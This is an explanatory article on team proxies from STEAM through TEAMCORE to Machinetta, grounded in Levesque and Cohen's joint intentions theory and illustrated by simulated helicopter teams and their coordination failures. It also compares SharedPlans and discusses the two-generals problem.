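# Team proxies built on joint intentions theory, from STEAM to TEAMCORE and Machinetta

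## Why teams of robots and people were given proxies

A team proxy is a program that coordinates with the rest of a team on behalf of one member, which may be a robot, a piece of software or a person. The proxies exchange messages, track the team's goals, and look for a replacement when a member fails at its job. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built a series of these systems from 1999 onward. The work grew out of problems with a company of simulated helicopters and drew on a logical theory of joint action from 1990.

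### The helicopter company

In the mid-1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was developing a synthetic battlefield, a network of linked simulators for military training and rehearsal. The simulated vehicles could follow a route or attack an objective, but a human controller had to guide them from one task to the next (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997, *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*). The agency wanted several thousand vehicles in a single exercise, which would have required a great many controllers. The institute therefore wrote artificial pilots for a company of up to eight attack helicopters. Each pilot was an agent, a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Another agent commanded the company. A human played the battalion commander one level up, who sent down orders and approved or rejected the company's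 plan.

On a typical mission, the helicopter company flew 25 to 50 kilometres to a holding point. One or two scouts went ahead to check the battle position, the place from which the company would attack, and reported back. The rest then moved up, hid behind ridges, and rose to fire missiles before dropping back down. Afterwards the company regrouped and flew home.

The programmers wrote all this coordination by hand. A scout's program had one step for flying to the battle position and another for telling the waiting pilots that it had finished scouting. To fly in formation, each pilot except the leader followed a "partner", and eventually all coordination within a group ran through these partners.

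This was good enough with two or three pilots and a few enemy vehicles. Then the team grew, and experienced human pilots began to specify harder missions. In October 1995 the company took part in a three-day exercise with up to 400 agents on the battlefield. Each helicopter pilot agent ran on about 1,000 rules. Milind Tambe reported in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (1996) that the company's tactics were adequate, but that the exercise exposed serious problems with its teamwork.

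A year later, Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) listed nine breakdowns from the demonstrations and exercises of 1995 and 1996. In one, a scout crashed into a hillside on its way to the battle position. The other pilots had instructions to wait for its message, so they waited indefinitely. In another, only a scout reached the holding point because every other helicopter had crashed or been shot down. The scout still surveyed the battle position and then waited for the rest of the company.

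In another case, the commander flew home alone and left its own pilots at the battle position. Tambe's 1996 paper attributes this to the partner scheme. The enemy had shot down the commander's partner, and the commander then failed to coordinate with anyone else. Another time, while the company was evading an enemy vehicle, one pilot destroyed the vehicle with gunfire and told no one, so the company planned a roundabout route to avoid a threat that was already gone.

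Tambe presents the nine failures as a small sample and doesn't count the runs that went well, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. The failures are more useful for diagnosing what went wrong. In these four cases, each pilot did roughly what its program prescribed, but acted on information that was out of date or that its teammates lacked. Only the crash was a failure of flying or shooting.

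### Why more plans did not help

Tambe's group first tried writing a specific plan for each breakdown, such as what the others should do when a scout crashes. But the programmers had no framework for predicting breakdowns, so they could write a plan for one only after it had happened in an actual run. Bigger teams and more complex missions kept producing new ones. Plans about scouts and battle positions were also hard to reuse elsewhere, so the programmers would have to start from nothing on the next application.

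Tambe roughly estimated how much programming the old approach would have required for the later version of the attack mission, which contained 17 team activities. For the pilots merely to begin and end each activity together, it would have needed three message routines per activity (to request a commitment, confirm it and announce the activity's end), or 51 in total. If the pilots were also to judge when a message was worth sending, the total would pass a hundred. This estimate comes from the designer of the competing method. Tambe accepts that a competent programmer would spot the pattern in those 51 routines and write something more general, but he answers that his own system already contains the generalisations such a programmer would arrive at.

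A problem of representation underlay the problem of effort. Each pilot's program was a hierarchy of that pilot's own activities, with executing the mission at the top, engaging the enemy below it, and hiding and unhiding the helicopter below that. The hierarchy stored company activities, such as engaging the enemy, in the same form as individual ones, such as hiding behind a ridge. A pilot therefore could not tell which of its activities involved teammates, or which teammates they involved.

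Some team activities were missing from the hierarchy. For example, the scouts look over the battle position while the others wait at the holding point, which is one joint activity that no single helicopter performs. The pilots kept waiting for the dead scout because their programs contained an instruction to wait for a message, but no record that sending it was the scout's part of the company's joint activity. The crash made that activity impossible, but the instruction to wait stayed in force.

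Tambe instead gave every member the same general model of teamwork, in addition to its knowledge of helicopters. He called his version STEAM, short for "a Shell for TEAMwork". Members have explicit descriptions of what the team is doing and rules about their obligations to one another in any activity. One rule requires a member that discovers a shared goal is over to tell the others. The rule is not specific to helicopters, but it applies to both the commander who left and the pilot who destroyed the vehicle.

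The group tested whether rules this general would carry over to new teams. In the attack company, 283 of each agent's 1,575 rules came from STEAM. All 283 carried over to the group's second team, transport helicopters with armed escorts, with no new rules for coordination or communication. Players in simulated soccer used only 110 of them, or 38 per cent, in part because they often failed to recognise that a teammate had botched a pass, and so had little use for rules about making up for a teammate's failure. The general model removed the need to foresee every breakdown, but a team member still had to notice each one as it happened.

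### From better pilots to proxies

STEAM's rules were part of each pilot's own program. This was feasible because the same group had written all the pilots in Soar, a general architecture for building agents. Tambe also thought the rules belonged there. He cited with approval the computer scientist Barbara Grosz's view that designers have to build teamwork in from the start and cannot patch it on later. He contrasted STEAM with systems that add a collaboration layer to an existing program, and argued that STEAM's tighter coupling suits deeply nested team activities better.

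Two years later his group was building such a layer. In *Toward Team-Oriented Programming* (1999), Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues wanted to simulate the evacuation of stranded civilians with eleven existing agents: eight helicopter pilots, a route planner, an agent that gathered information about threats, and an interface through which a human commander entered the locations. The agents came from different developers, were written in four programming languages and ran on two operating systems. The group wanted to reuse them without modification, so instead of inserting STEAM's rules into each one, it put the rules into a separate program and attached a copy to every agent. These programs were the first proxies in the line, and the system was called TEAMCORE.

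The change mattered even more for people, because programmers cannot modify a person at all. By 2000, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues were assigning a proxy to each agent or human in the team, and the proxies themselves worked as a team (*Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*).

*Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate* (Scerri, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) describes a partly simulated, partly physical test bed for earthquake response. Software agents drive fire trucks around a simulated city, and a human acts as fire chief. When civilians are trapped in a burning building, a robot and a human paramedic can go in to look for them. Any robot, agent or person that can fill a role counts as a team member. The paramedic and the robot each carry a hand-held computer that runs their own proxy.

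A team plan explicitly describes a team activity, including the conditions for starting and ending it. A plan for the burning building might start when someone reports trapped civilians and end when everybody is out. A role is the part of the plan that one member or subteam performs, such as searching the rooms or treating the injured. The plan is abstract in that it assigns the search to the robot but leaves how to search to the robot's own software.

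If the robot finds an injured person it cannot help, it can offer the job to an available paramedic and perhaps take over the paramedic's search of another part of the building. Whether to make that swap is a coordination decision, a choice about how the team works together. Other examples are whether to abandon a plan and whom to ask when a role becomes vacant. The proxy has no part in other decisions, such as how to dress the wound.

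Scerri and colleagues argue that teams of robots and people have a particular reason to use proxies, because their members range from people, who are very good at working with others, to robots with no social ability. A proxy lets each member meet the same obligations to the team, such as reporting that a plan is complete, and handles the routine part of this for the member automatically.

A proxy that acts for a person has to judge which decisions it can make without asking. This problem did not arise in the helicopter company, whose members were all programs. Tambe and colleagues illustrate it with office meetings. If the person due to lead a discussion is absent, another person's proxy could commit its user to step in because it knows the user is familiar with the topic. Some users would welcome this and others would object, and the same user might feel differently on another day. A proxy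 that checked every decision with its user would avoid unwelcome commitments but would keep asking the user to confirm trivial things.

### The line of descent

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) and *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) set out joint intentions theory, which says that a convoy differs from ordinary traffic because its drivers share a joint commitment. STEAM (1997) turned the theory into rules that working agents could follow, and TEAMCORE (1999) moved those rules out of the agents and into proxies. The Electric Elves system gave nine people a proxy each, and the proxies worked out when to consult them. It ran around the clock at the institute from 1 June 2000, according to *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002). *A prototype infrastructure for distributed robot-agent-person teams* (2003) argued that earlier proxies had taken too much of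 the coordination away from team members, and Machinetta, from about 2003, returned part of it to them.

These systems differ in three ways. The first is how they represent the team plan, since the pilots at the holding point could not detect the collapse of an activity that their programs did not describe. The second is how they include people. The battalion commander in the helicopter exercises stood above the team and sent it orders, whereas the paramedic fills a role inside the team and has a proxy like everyone else's. The third is which coordination decisions the proxies hand over to people, and what the rest of the team does if a person does not answer.

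## Joint intentions: what it takes for a team to be committed

The rules that make a proxy report to its teammates go back to *On Acting Together*, a short logic paper by Levesque and colleagues. They imagine two drivers, A and B, of whom only A knows the way to B's house. The drivers set off in separate cars, with A leading until B recognises the route.

### A convoy without a joint commitment

Levesque and colleagues argue that joint action takes more than each driver intending to do their part as long as the other does, and each knowing this about the other. Earlier accounts, by the philosophers Tuomela and Miller and by the computer scientists Grosz and Sidner, treated roughly these conditions as enough. They aren't enough, on Levesque and colleagues' view, because either driver may learn something privately. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives after all, he has to give up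 on leading B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from driving off without explanation. If B recognises a street, the job is done as far as B is concerned, and B may pull over.

Consideration for the other driver doesn't solve the problem. Even if neither has learned anything new, each knows that the other might have. When A turns, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way now, and drive on. Or A would stop if B did, but B doesn't know this and keeps driving a failing car for fear that A would misread a stop. These doubts can go on to any depth. The drivers' original mutual belief can't settle them, because the doubts are about whether the original intentions still stand.

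In a real convoy, A signals the start, the two drivers keep each other in sight, and B signals when B recognises the way. Until then, A assumes that B is still following. The drivers don't have to negotiate each of these habits. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of joint commitment that would imply them.

### Building the definition

Their definitions use a small logical vocabulary:

| Notation | Meaning |
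|---|---|
| BEL(x, p) | x believes p |
| GOAL(x, p) | x has p as a goal |
| MB(x, y, p) | x and y mutually believe p: both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later time |
| □p | p is true from now on |
| UNTIL(p, q) | q stays true until p is true |
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | not, and, or |

They also assume that agents know their own beliefs and goals, and that an agent's goals are consistent with its beliefs. An agent therefore cannot have a goal it believes is impossible.

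The starting point is the commitment of a single agent, a *persistent goal*:

```
PGOAL(x, p, q) =
    BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧
    UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q),
           GOAL(x, ◇p) )
```

In words, x believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. The escape clause, q, is x's reason for having the goal, which is usually a larger goal that p serves. A driver who heads for a petrol station because the tank is low can drop that goal on learning that the gauge is broken and the tank is full.

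An obvious way to get a joint version is to treat the pair as one agent and replace belief with mutual belief throughout:

```
MG(x, y, p) = MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p))

JPG, first attempt (x, y, p, q) =
    MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧
    UNTIL( MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q),
           MG(x, y, p) )
```

MG, a mutual goal, means that x and y mutually believe that both want p. Levesque and colleagues credit Henry Kautz with noticing why this definition fails. Suppose x alone discovers that p is impossible. Then x can no longer have p as a goal, so MG is false. But the definition says that MG lasts until x and y *mutually* believe that p is over, and y doesn't know yet. The UNTIL clause is therefore false. Since the clause is a claim about the whole future, it was false from the start, and x and y never had a joint goal. On this definition, two agents can be committed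 to each other only if neither can ever find out privately that the goal is over.

If the goal lapsed as soon as the members stopped mutually believing in it, any uncertainty about a teammate would end the agreement, as it did with the two cars.

The solution is to require less of each member while the commitment lasts. Levesque and colleagues define a *weak goal*, which x holds in relation to a teammate y:

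```
WG(x, y, p) =
    [ ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ]
  ∨ [ BEL(x, p)   ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)) ]
  ∨ [ BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)) ]
```

Either x still wants p, or x believes that p has been achieved and wants the two of them to mutually believe it, or x believes that p is impossible and wants them to mutually believe that. A *joint persistent goal* is the failed definition with weak goals in its final clause:

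```
WMG(x, y, p) = MB(x, y, WG(x, y, p) ∧ WG(y, x, p))

JPG(x, y, p, q) =
    MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧
    UNTIL( MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q),
           WMG(x, y, p) )
```

At first, both members want p, and they mutually believe this. After that, each can assume only that the other is either still working on p or trying to let them know why not.

Under the joint definition, the commitment ends once the team mutually believes that q, the reason for the work, is false, whatever the status of p. Levesque and colleagues suggest that q could also contain an expiry date, or a condition that no unresolvable disagreement has arisen. Their definition of a weak goal doesn't cover a member that privately learns that q is false. *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen, 1996) adds this case, so that this member too must try to make the discovery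 mutually believed and can't just leave without telling the team.

The last definition is *joint intention*, for cases in which the goal is to perform an action a together:

```
JI(x, y, a, q) = JPG(x, y, DONE(x, y, K?; a), q)

    where K = UNTIL( DONE(x, y, a), MB(x, y, DOING(x, y, a)) )
```

K is the condition that x and y mutually believe they are doing a until they have done it, and "K?; a" means that a happens with K true at its start. So x and y are jointly committed to having done a while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. This doesn't give either of them an intention to do their own part independent of the other's. Someone who has agreed to help lift a piano has no reason to lift one end alone, and may refuse to lift if they discover that the other person can't.

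### When members have to communicate

Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal implies an individual one for each member:

```
JPG(x, y, p)  implies  PGOAL(x, p) ∧ PGOAL(y, p)
```

As long as x believes neither that p is true nor that p is impossible, x and y can't mutually believe either of these things, so x's weak goal must still be in force. Two of the three forms of weak goal require x to have discovered something about p. Since x hasn't, x's weak goal must take the third form, in which x simply wants p. This result answers the philosopher John Searle's question of where individual intentions come from if a joint intention is more than their sum. It also rules out the behaviour that broke up the convoy, because a member can drop the goal only after learning something about the goal itself, not on the suspicion that a teammate has dropped it.

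Two further theorems cover private discoveries. Suppose x comes to believe that p has been achieved, or that it is impossible, before this is mutually believed. If x doesn't later change its mind, x then has a *persistent* goal of making the discovery mutually believed. The joint persistent goal no longer holds, since x can't be committed to something it considers finished or hopeless. In the convoy, if B recognises the way home, B can't just turn off, because B is still committed to letting A know.

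Since agents usually reach mutual belief by talking, the definitions show when team members have to communicate. They must do so at the start, because the commitment requires mutual belief about what each of them wants, and again whenever one of them learns privately that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A joint intention also requires them to maintain the mutual belief that they are doing the action. Levesque and colleagues use this requirement to explain why people say "Ready", signal that they are passing a turn, and say "uh-huh" to reassure a speaker. They add that contracts normally name concrete deliverables for the related reason that a party has to be able to show it has done the work.

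The theory also has the stranger consequence that a member must keep working even when it believes its teammate is about to explain why the work is pointless. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because the member knows its teammate is committed to rescuing it from a futile task, and because the project would collapse if everybody quit at the first doubt. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each play safe both end up worse off. According to Cohen and Levesque, members accept the overhead of joint activity in return for sharing the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

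A joint commitment requires each agent to trust the other, to believe that the other trusts it, and so on. If x merely believes that y believes that x is suspicious, the two don't mutually believe that they share the goal, so there is no joint commitment, even if one of them thinks there is. Levesque and colleagues apply this to international treaties but offer no method for building that trust.

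### Forming a commitment by request and confirmation

A joint persistent goal describes a team that already exists. Smith and Cohen worked out how agents could create one by exchanging messages. They wanted a language that software agents could share with people, since people would often delegate the tasks or do some of the work. (Whether a person can hold such a commitment through a proxy is a separate matter.)

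They treat a request as an attempt, meaning an act by which the speaker hopes to achieve one result and is determined to achieve at least a smaller one. When x asks y to do a, x hopes that y will do it because x wants it done, so the request would not succeed if y did a by accident. At minimum, x is determined to get y to believe that x's commitment is mutually believed. If x finds out that this has failed, for instance because the message got lost, x can be expected to try again.

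By making a request, x takes on a commitment before y has replied. Smith and Cohen call this commitment a *persistent weak achievement goal*, which is the weak goal with persistent goals in place of ordinary ones. If x then learns that the task has become impossible or pointless, x must tell y, even though y has promised nothing. Smith and Cohen accept that x is putting effort into a team that may never form, and consider this practical because x can count on y to answer yes or no. Their proof that a request creates the commitment assumes sincerity, meaning that no agent wants another to believe something false.

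If y refuses, it asserts that it will never take on the commitment. This makes x's goal of having y do the task impossible and frees x from it, though x may still try to get the task done another way. If y confirms, it asserts that it holds a matching persistent weak achievement goal, conditional on x's. Smith and Cohen prove that when x and y mutually know that the request and confirmation took place, they have a joint persistent goal that y do a. The escape clause q is x's commitment, so if x withdraws the request, y no longer has that reason to act.

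Disbanding the team takes two more messages. After y reports that the task is done and x believes it, neither still has the goal of getting it done. But they don't yet mutually believe that it is done, so neither is free until x replies that it agrees.

In Tambe's restatement of the protocol for teams of any size, one member makes the request, all the others must confirm, and a single refusal prevents the commitment from forming. In STEAM, a team leader makes the request.

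The protocol does not cover a member that confirms and then changes its mind without having discovered anything. Smith and Cohen concede in a footnote that their model cannot treat this as a broken commitment, though that seems the natural description, and implies instead that there never was a commitment. Kautz's objection to the first definition had the same form, and the introduction of weak goals resolved it for discoveries but not for changes of mind.

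Vieira, Moreira and colleagues argue in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that giving languages of this kind a satisfactory meaning has proved extremely hard, partly because the definitions refer to agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. This is a serious problem in an open network of programs written by strangers, where nobody can check whether a program "believes" what it asserts. It matters less when one group builds the whole team and decides which stored data count as a belief.

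### SharedPlans, the main alternative

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents SharedPlans, a theory that, unlike joint intentions theory, has no joint attitude. Team members have intentions *to* do things themselves and intentions *that* something be the case. In the paper's running example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate intends to make the appetizer and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. She doesn't plan his cooking, but she avoids getting in his way and considers helping if he runs into trouble.

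The two theories differ in how much the members must agree about method. A joint persistent goal concerns an outcome, but Tambe, citing the computer scientist Nick Jennings, notes that members who share only an outcome could pursue different routes to it and cancel out each other's work. Grosz and Kraus therefore require the group to mutually believe in a recipe, a set of smaller actions with constraints on how to perform them. The recipe may be partial, as long as the group has a plan for completing it. One member or a subgroup must also have a plan for each smaller action. The others don't need to know the details, only that a workable recipe exists.

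This matters when Kate and Dan have only one lasagna pan. If Kate intended only that dinner get made, she could use the pan for her spinach squares and assume that Dan would switch to spaghetti. She can't do this if she intends that Dan be able to make *lasagna*.

In joint intentions theory, members who jointly intend an action care about each other's parts and won't deliberately make them impossible. But Grosz and Kraus object that the theory's early versions deal only with actions whose parts are all specified in advance. That leaves out cases like a helicopter company that meets enemy vehicles on the way and has to work out its next step as it goes.

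SharedPlans also covers tasks that have not yet been assigned to anyone. The group mutually believes that some member could do the task, and each member is considering an intention that somebody do it. Once members adopt that intention, each has to consider volunteering or persuading someone else. Joint intentions theory has no comparable mechanism, and the helicopter company needed one. In one of the breakdowns Tambe lists, the initial orders assigned nobody to scout, and the whole company waited at the holding point indefinitely. The SharedPlans approach can duplicate effort, since several members may deliberate about the same unassigned task at once. Grosz and Kraus leave it to designers to weigh that duplication against the time it takes to choose someone.

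The sharpest disagreement is over where the duty to communicate comes from. Joint intentions theory makes it part of the definition of commitment. Grosz and Kraus call this requirement strong and rigid, and derive communication from other intentions instead. Suppose Dan finds that he can't make the lasagna. He still intends that he and Kate make dinner, and he believes that telling her would help, so he considers telling her. If he wants to abandon dinner altogether, he no longer has that intention, and whether he tells her depends on what else he cares about, such as whether he wants her to cook with him again. Some people would explain themselves and others wouldn't, and Grosz and Kraus see it as an advantage that designers can build agents of either kind.

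This flexibility may be realistic for a cook, but it would have made the pilots' safety depend on the other intentions of the commander who flew home without them. Other theorists instead ground the duty in obligations the parties have to one another. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes accounts by Tuomela, Margaret Gilbert and Cristiano Castelfranchi in which agreements or commitments create these obligations, so an agent who leaves silently has wronged somebody.

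Tambe compares the two theories on practical grounds. Joint intentions theory requires a message when a team activity ends, with no further reasoning. An agent that follows SharedPlans has to work out that the team can't start its next action until everyone knows the last one is over. But SharedPlans reasoning can produce messages that joint intentions theory doesn't require. For example, scouts who report that they have finished scouting should also report where the enemy is, because the others need the coordinates to choose firing positions. Tambe built STEAM on joint intentions theory and borrowed from SharedPlans where joint intentions theory fell short.

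### Can a team reach mutual belief?

Both theories use mutual belief throughout. Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that members can always reach it, and explicitly exclude cases where communication is impossible. A result about computer networks from the same year calls that assumption into question.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses an old puzzle about two generals on opposite hilltops. They win if they attack together, but either loses by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A proposes to attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B now won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of "A knows that B knows", but no finite number of deliveries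 is enough for them to attack together.

The proof is by induction. If no messages are delivered, B doesn't know of the plan, so there can be no joint attack. Now suppose that k delivered messages are not enough for a joint attack but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other one must attack whether it arrives or not. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. If a protocol guarantees that the generals never attack separately, they therefore never attack at all, even if every message is delivered.

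Halpern and Moses generalise this using *common knowledge*, which has the same infinitely nested structure as mutual belief but requires knowledge, which must be true, rather than belief. When message delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. As *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the result, the generals can't even have common knowledge that a single message was delivered.

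This affects the request-and-confirm theorem, which assumes that x and y mutually know that the exchange took place. They never do on an unreliable channel, and Smith and Cohen acknowledge that they rely on reliable ones. The result also undermines the weak goal. A member that discovers the goal is over is supposed to have mutual belief of this as its new goal. But goals must be consistent with beliefs, so a member that believes mutual belief is unattainable can't have it as a goal. The definition then fails in the same way as the first attempt did in Kautz's example.

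One reply is that the theory requires only mutual *belief*, and beliefs can be false. If both members follow a convention of treating a sent message as received, then whenever the message arrives, they mutually believe its content. When it gets lost, the sender wrongly thinks they do and can't tell that anything went wrong. Halpern and Moses call such an assumption *internally knowledge consistent* if nothing the members will ever encounter contradicts it. Finding a pilot still waiting at the holding point after a lost message would contradict it. Under this reply, the definitions can be satisfied, but they no longer guarantee that nobody gets left behind.

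Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge, which correspond to acting together eventually or within a bounded time, and show that groups can attain these in many systems where they cannot attain the full version. These weaker forms are enough for most teamwork. The generals lose if one of them attacks alone, but a convoy suffers little if A hears a minute late that B knows the way. The reply works better, though, for networks that delay messages than for those that lose them.

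The escape clause q helps in a different way. Levesque and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date in it, which fits an exception that Halpern and Moses allow. If everybody can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any messages. A commitment that lapses at five can therefore end cleanly even if the radio is dead. But members can't learn from a clock whether the task succeeded, or use it to form a new commitment in mid-mission. Designers can also install common knowledge in advance by building the same information into every member before it joins. This is possible for general rules of teamwork, but not for events during the mission, such as a scout crashing.

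Tambe, Grosz and Kraus, and Smith and Cohen all treat their logics as specifications for designers, not as formulas for agents to use in proofs. A designer can have a working system stop after one confirmation, or resend until it receives a reply, and accept that the team will occasionally split. Each further acknowledgement reduces one doubt but requires another message, and the logics provide no rule for when to stop.

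## How STEAM represents a team plan and repairs it when a member fails

To report that a joint goal is over, a pilot needs a program that records which of its goals are joint. Tambe therefore changed how the pilots stored their activities and based STEAM's rules about commitment on the new representation.

### Team plans and the team state

Soar agents store their activities as *operators*, each with rules for when to select it, what to do while it is active, and when to stop. STEAM keeps the pilots' hierarchy of operators but allows an operator to belong to a team. Such an operator is a team plan, with the same three sets of rules as an individual agent's operator.

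In the attack company, executing the mission and engaging the enemy became team plans, while firing weapons remained an individual activity. When the company engages the enemy, its members hold a joint intention to engage, and each then forms an individual intention to use its own weapons. The hierarchy also gained a single team plan for waiting while the scouts look over the battle position, with the scouts' flight and the other pilots' wait as its parts.

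When a pilot selects an operator, STEAM labels it with whoever is to carry it out: the pilot alone, a subteam or the whole company. These labels aren't fixed in advance. If a subteam is to carry out a step alone, the other members track only whether it still intends to do that step. For example, the pilots at the holding point need to know if the scouts can no longer scout, but not which route the scouts take.

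Each pilot also keeps a private state, which holds what it has observed and worked out for itself, and a *team state*, which models what the team mutually believes. For the transport helicopters, the team state includes the coordinates of the landing zone and more basic facts such as the team's members, leader, radio channels and possible subteams. A pilot that belongs to a subteam can keep a separate state for that subteam.

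The members have no shared memory, so a team of eight has eight copies of the team state. To keep the copies consistent, STEAM lets a team's state be changed only by a team plan that the team jointly intends. A pilot that spots a tank can record it in its private state immediately, but the tank is added to the team state only as part of the joint activity, normally through a broadcast that leads everyone to update their copies.

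Each pilot's own copy of the team state gives it a practical substitute for mutual belief. To find out whether the team mutually believes something, the pilot looks it up in that copy instead of reasoning about what each member believes the others believe. However, a lost radio message can leave two copies that disagree without either pilot noticing.

### Starting and ending a team plan

STEAM starts a team plan with a version of Smith and Cohen's exchange of requests and confirmations. The leader broadcasts a request to adopt the plan and thereby takes on a persistent weak achievement goal, the commitment a requester holds before anyone has replied. The subordinates wait for this broadcast, then take turns announcing that they have adopted the same commitment. Once all of them have announced it, the team has a joint intention and can begin. If any of them haven't announced it within a time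 limit, the leader repeats its request.

In one of the breakdowns of 1995 and 1996, a pilot processed its orders first and flew to the battle position while the others were still at base. Under the new protocol, a pilot can't start the mission until the whole company has committed to it.

In theory, a single refusal blocks the commitment, but in STEAM a subordinate that prefers a different plan accepts the leader's choice. Tambe regarded negotiation between team members as a substantial research problem and left it for later. A subordinate's commitment still requires it to tell the team if it learns before the start that the plan is already achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

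Once a joint intention is in place, members can end the plan only by updating the team state. The designer lists the conditions under which each plan is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. When something in a pilot's private state matches one of these conditions and is missing from its team state, the pilot considers broadcasting it, but may decide that the message isn't worth sending. A pilot that receives the broadcast checks the fact against the plan's conditions, updates its own team state and ends the plan too. The message goes only to the team or subteam that holds the joint intention, so two helicopters observing the enemy together don't have to tell the whole company when they finish.

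For example, suppose the company is flying home and the fourth pilot sees enemy tanks ahead. This makes the current flight plan unachievable. The pilot doesn't take evasive action on its own. It broadcasts this message:

```
ν4 terminate-JPG fly-flight-plan evade tank elaborations 61000 41000 right
```

The first part identifies the sender (ν4) and calls on the team to drop the joint persistent goal of flying the planned route, because it has to evade a tank. The numbers and the word "right" give the tank's position and heading. The pilot includes them because the designer has declared that the next activity, evasion, depends on them.

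Explicit plans also made the team easier to modify. The company originally flew over enemy vehicles on its route, but the human pilots who advised the programmers later wanted it to go around them. The programmers had to write the evasive manoeuvres, but for coordination they only added a condition to the flight plan stating that an enemy vehicle makes the plan unachievable. The existing rules then made the whole company end the plan together, even if only one pilot had seen the vehicle.

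### How a member's failure affects the plan

Some failures matter more than others. A company can still attack if one of its eight helicopters runs out of ammunition, but it can't scout a battle position without scouts. STEAM therefore needs to know how each team plan depends on its members' roles. Designers describe this with three relationships, in which OP is the team plan and op₁ to opₙ are the members' parts in it:

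```
AND-combination:    OP  ⟺  op₁ ∧ op₂ ∧ ... ∧ opₙ
OR-combination:     OP  ⟺  op₁ ∨ op₂ ∨ ... ∨ opₙ
Role dependency:    opᵢ  ⟹  opⱼ
```

In an AND-combination, the plan succeeds only if every role is performed, while in an OR-combination performing one role is enough. A role dependency means that member i can perform its role only if member j performs its own. Roles may belong to subteams as well as individuals.

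Designers can combine these. Under (op₁ ∨ op₂) ∧ op₃, the plan survives the loss of either the first or the second member, but not the third. The formula (op₁ ∨ op₂) ∧ (op₁ ⟹ op₂) reduces to op₂, because the first member can do nothing without the second. Flying in formation has this structure. It is an OR-combination in which every helicopter depends on the one in the lead, so the plan fails if the leader crashes, however many others are still flying.

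The formulas treat a role as either performed or not performed. Engaging the enemy is an OR-combination, so its formula still holds when only one armed helicopter remains of the company's eight. A designer who wants the company to give up sooner has to add a separate condition.

Before members can apply any of these formulas, they have to find out that a teammate has stopped performing its role. How they do this depends partly on the setting. In the battlefield simulator, a pilot can infer it from seeing a helicopter destroyed. Soccer players have to work out from a teammate's movements what it is trying to do, such as running to receive a pass. Members also learn about failures from each other's messages. In any setting, a role that nobody has been assigned counts as unperformed, and a subteam has failed if none of its members can perform their roles.

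### Repairing the plan

When members infer that a team plan has become unachievable, they start another team plan called *repair*. Because repair is a joint activity, the whole team is committed to it, and members must tell each other whether it has succeeded, failed or become unnecessary. If the original plan failed for a reason specific to the mission, such as tanks on the route, the repair is also mission-specific. If it failed because of a problem with a role, each member uses STEAM's general repair procedure.

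Tambe illustrates the procedure with the company whose orders assigned nobody to scout. In STEAM, the plan of waiting while scouts examine the battle position is an AND-combination of the scouts' role and the non-scouts' role. Nobody fills the scouting role, so it counts as unperformed, and the members conclude that the plan is unachievable and begin repair. Each member then looks for the cause and finds a *critical role failure*, meaning that one role's failure has made the whole plan unachievable.

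Next, they look for a substitute. Each member compares the requirements of scouting with its own capabilities and those of other members and subteams. This comparison relies on knowledge about helicopters, since the general rules don't cover what scouting requires. Any member or subteam that caused the failure is ineligible. Here, one of the remaining subteams can scout.

The members must then rule out any candidate whose existing duties are already critical, because moving it would leave those duties undone. Tambe gives the example of a member with a part in an AND-combination. Taken literally, this would exclude every helicopter at the holding point, since the scouting plan is itself an AND-combination. A sample rule in his appendix suggests a narrower reading, in which a member's failure in an AND-combination is critical only if nobody else is performing the same part. On that reading,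 a subteam can leave to scout if another subteam stays behind to wait.

The leader of the eligible subteam volunteers it for the role and must announce this to the company, because finding a substitute achieves the goal of the repair plan, and members have to establish mutual belief that a joint goal has been achieved. The members of the subteam then delete their old role of waiting and any other commitments that conflict with scouting. The company resumes its plan with the new scouts. Tambe expects that the new assignment won't disrupt the team's other activities, because it applies only within this team plan and follows the earlier check for conflicts. The procedure has no step for choosing between two candidates that volunteer at the same moment.

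Some failures affect only one member. If a helicopter depends on a teammate that has crashed but the team's plan can continue, that helicopter looks for another teammate to depend on. In early experiments with Soar's learning mechanism, after a formation leader crashed, another pilot also learned specific rules for taking over the lead and telling the team, so it would no longer have to reason through the general procedure each time.

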